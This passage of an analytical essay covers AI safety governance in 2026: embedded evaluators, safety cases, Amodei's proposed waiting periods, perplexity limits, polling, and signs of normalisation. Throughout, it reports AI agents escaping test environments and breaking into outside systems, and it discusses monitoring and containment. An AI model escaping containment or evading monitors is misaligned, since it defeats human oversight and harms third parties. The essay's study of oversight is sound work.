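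Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi thinks the four groups are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to widen the arrangement.

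The restriction on conversations matters because earlier problems came to light through coworkers. At Peach Bottom, the regulator learned about the sleeping operators from six engineers who worked beside them. An evaluator who speaks only to approved staff is much less likely to hear such reports.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company resumed training three days after that date. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

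By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Such a document could become what Lee Clarke calls a fantasy document if its authors assume that the monitoring will work. It would be more useful if it listed the observations that would prove it wrong, so that an evaluator could look for them.

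California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court can compel a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which no evaluator can do. The details of TEPCO's delay over the tsunami estimate came out that way.

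### The argument over a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he announced Anthropic's delay and asked Congress for a law. He still opposes stopping AI development entirely, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

His proposal would cover only frontier companies, which would have to assess risks when they start training a model, start using it internally and release it. A government agency or a licensed tester would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every company covered would have to accept embedded evaluators. An agency would also set thresholds of ability that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but the essay gives no values for them.

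The most unusual part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks current systems can't do this but may be able to soon. He wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps develop the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait.

A waiting period has little effect while development is slow and a large one if development becomes fast. Suppose it takes t days to build each generation of models and w days of waiting before that generation can work on the next. The number of generations in a year is then

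365 / (t + w)

If t is 60 days, there are about six generations a year without a wait, five with a 14-day wait and between two and three with a 90-day wait. If automation reduced t to 5 days, those figures would rise to 73, 19 and just under four. However short t becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's own rule would therefore do little to restrain the process that worries Amodei most, which may be why he asks Congress for a longer wait.

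Both versions exempt safety work. This is sensible, since people need to use the new model to study it, but it creates the kind of boundary that Clarke and Power write about. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable, and the company has an interest in how such work gets classified.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. He also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal departments would let incumbents keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker, which reports his view, is not a strong source, but the objection is serious. Amodei's proposal spares small companies, so it would not burden a start-up like Le Pogam's today, but it would burden one that was about to catch up with Anthropic.

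Another dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want it to shield companies from lawsuits. His position conflicts with what the Trump administration asked of Congress in March. A federal law that set a maximum could be weaker than what California already requires.

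Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

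OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word that actually came next, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave it 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computing to measure, and the result on a fixed text is hard to dispute. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning in steps. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI would combine perplexity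 with other tests, and any common limit will probably depend on those other tests.

### Whether the public is losing interest

Polls from before the breach suggest that worry about AI does not fade quickly. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and it was still 50 per cent in 2025. Public concern hardly moved after the warnings of 2023, although Anthony Downs would have expected it to decline and governments had turned towards economic growth by 2025.

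Pew's question covers jobs, schoolwork and fake images as well as catastrophe, so the overall result could stay steady while concern about any one of them rose or fell. To tell whether the alarm of 2026 has begun to fade, a pollster would need to ask the same question about losing control of AI before July, in September and after the November elections.

The elections are a poor measure of public worry about AI because voters may be reacting to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. People often object to these because of electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland. A voter may oppose a nearby data centre without fearing AI, or fear AI but welcome the construction jobs. A candidate's victory after campaigning against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of how many people worry about agents escaping from tests.

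Comparing counties could help separate fear of losing control of AI from opposition to local data centres. If that fear rose as much in counties without a planned data centre as in counties with one, local building cannot explain the rise. If it rose only near the building sites, the apparent alarm about AI may be mostly a dispute about land and electricity, which could end when the companies build somewhere else.

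Newspapers were still covering AI safety closely at the end of November. But Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record, so business reporters would have written about a delay to its next product in any case.

### The case that the alarm is overdone

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the incidents show engineers found leaks in their test environments and fixed them. The July agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI meant to keep them in a closed test. Ordinary customers do not use models in that state. OpenAI caught the September escape quickly, and the companies have since repaired many of the faults. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

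The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the companies contained the incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI announced anything. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, and Google disclosed its cases about four months late. The September escape is the best example of containment, and it happened after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences once.

Anthropic's review can also look more reassuring than it is, because three victims in 141,000 runs is only one for every 47,000. A model in a properly sealed test has no chance to break into anything, so the relevant total is the number of runs that left a path to the outside world open by mistake. That number may be small, as with the foam on the shuttle.

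The other sceptical argument is that alarm is good for business. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises that power, and the rules it asks for may hold back its rivals. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent after it announced the delay. Investors might have been expected to sell if the delay had been a real sacrifice.

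But one day's share price is weak evidence. Investors may have thought that six weeks of security work would protect the company from a theft or lawsuit that would cost far more than the delay, in which case the delay was both sincere and profitable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so its share price was changing a lot anyway. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up shares to leave.

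The sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether anyone has slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic updated its own leading models during the autumn, before it paused general releases. If one company delays while another speeds up, the risk to the public may hardly change. Amodei accepts this and gives it as a reason for a law. From the other side, thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standard is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company is racing towards more powerful AI while setting an example that its rivals may or may not follow.

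### Signs of learning and signs of normalisation

The companies have begun to turn emergency measures into procedures. The same procedure can mean that a company is learning or that it is getting used to the danger, and observations over the next year would help to tell which.

The simplest sign of progress would be independent verification of repairs. METR's new assessment covers monitoring, so it is well suited to checking whether OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found. If the next public report confirms the repairs, or explains why some of them failed, outsiders will no longer have to take the company's word. Another summary with undisclosed cuts would be a bad sign.

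Between August and October, OpenAI tightened its condition for restarting. When it reconnects its training systems to the internet, it should be able to name the test results that changed its mind, preferably ones it had chosen beforehand. If OpenAI reconnected them after a rival released a new model, without citing such results, that would look much more like normalisation.

Anthropic faces a similar choice in January. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it presents all its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Another delay would be strong evidence that it takes this condition seriously. Starting on time would prove little either way, since the work may be finished.

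The names that companies give to incidents will matter too. NASA's reviewers came to call foam damage "in-family" because it had happened so often. In September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days after one escape. If a similar escape in 2027 led only to a note in a log, the company might have good reasons, such as proof that the model could no longer reach anything important, or it might have stopped treating escapes as unusual. It would be easier to tell which explanation was right if the company had set a written rule beforehand about which kinds of escape stop training.

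A fall in disclosed incidents could mean either that fewer occurred or that companies searched less. Companies could avoid this ambiguity by publishing how many runs they reviewed, and in how many of those a model had a way out of its environment.

A few months without another escape would be weak evidence that safety has improved. OpenAI's July and September escapes came about ten weeks apart. If escapes continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next ten weeks would be e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The chance of none in thirty weeks would be about 5 per cent.

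OpenAI's spending on monitoring may give an earlier indication. Monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored, which is expensive, and a manager who has seen no escapes for a year will be tempted to cut it. OpenAI might find a cheaper method that catches just as much, and it could show this by planting test escapes and counting how many each method detects. If it cut monitoring because nothing had happened lately, it would be reasoning as NASA did in the 1990s about its run of safe flights.
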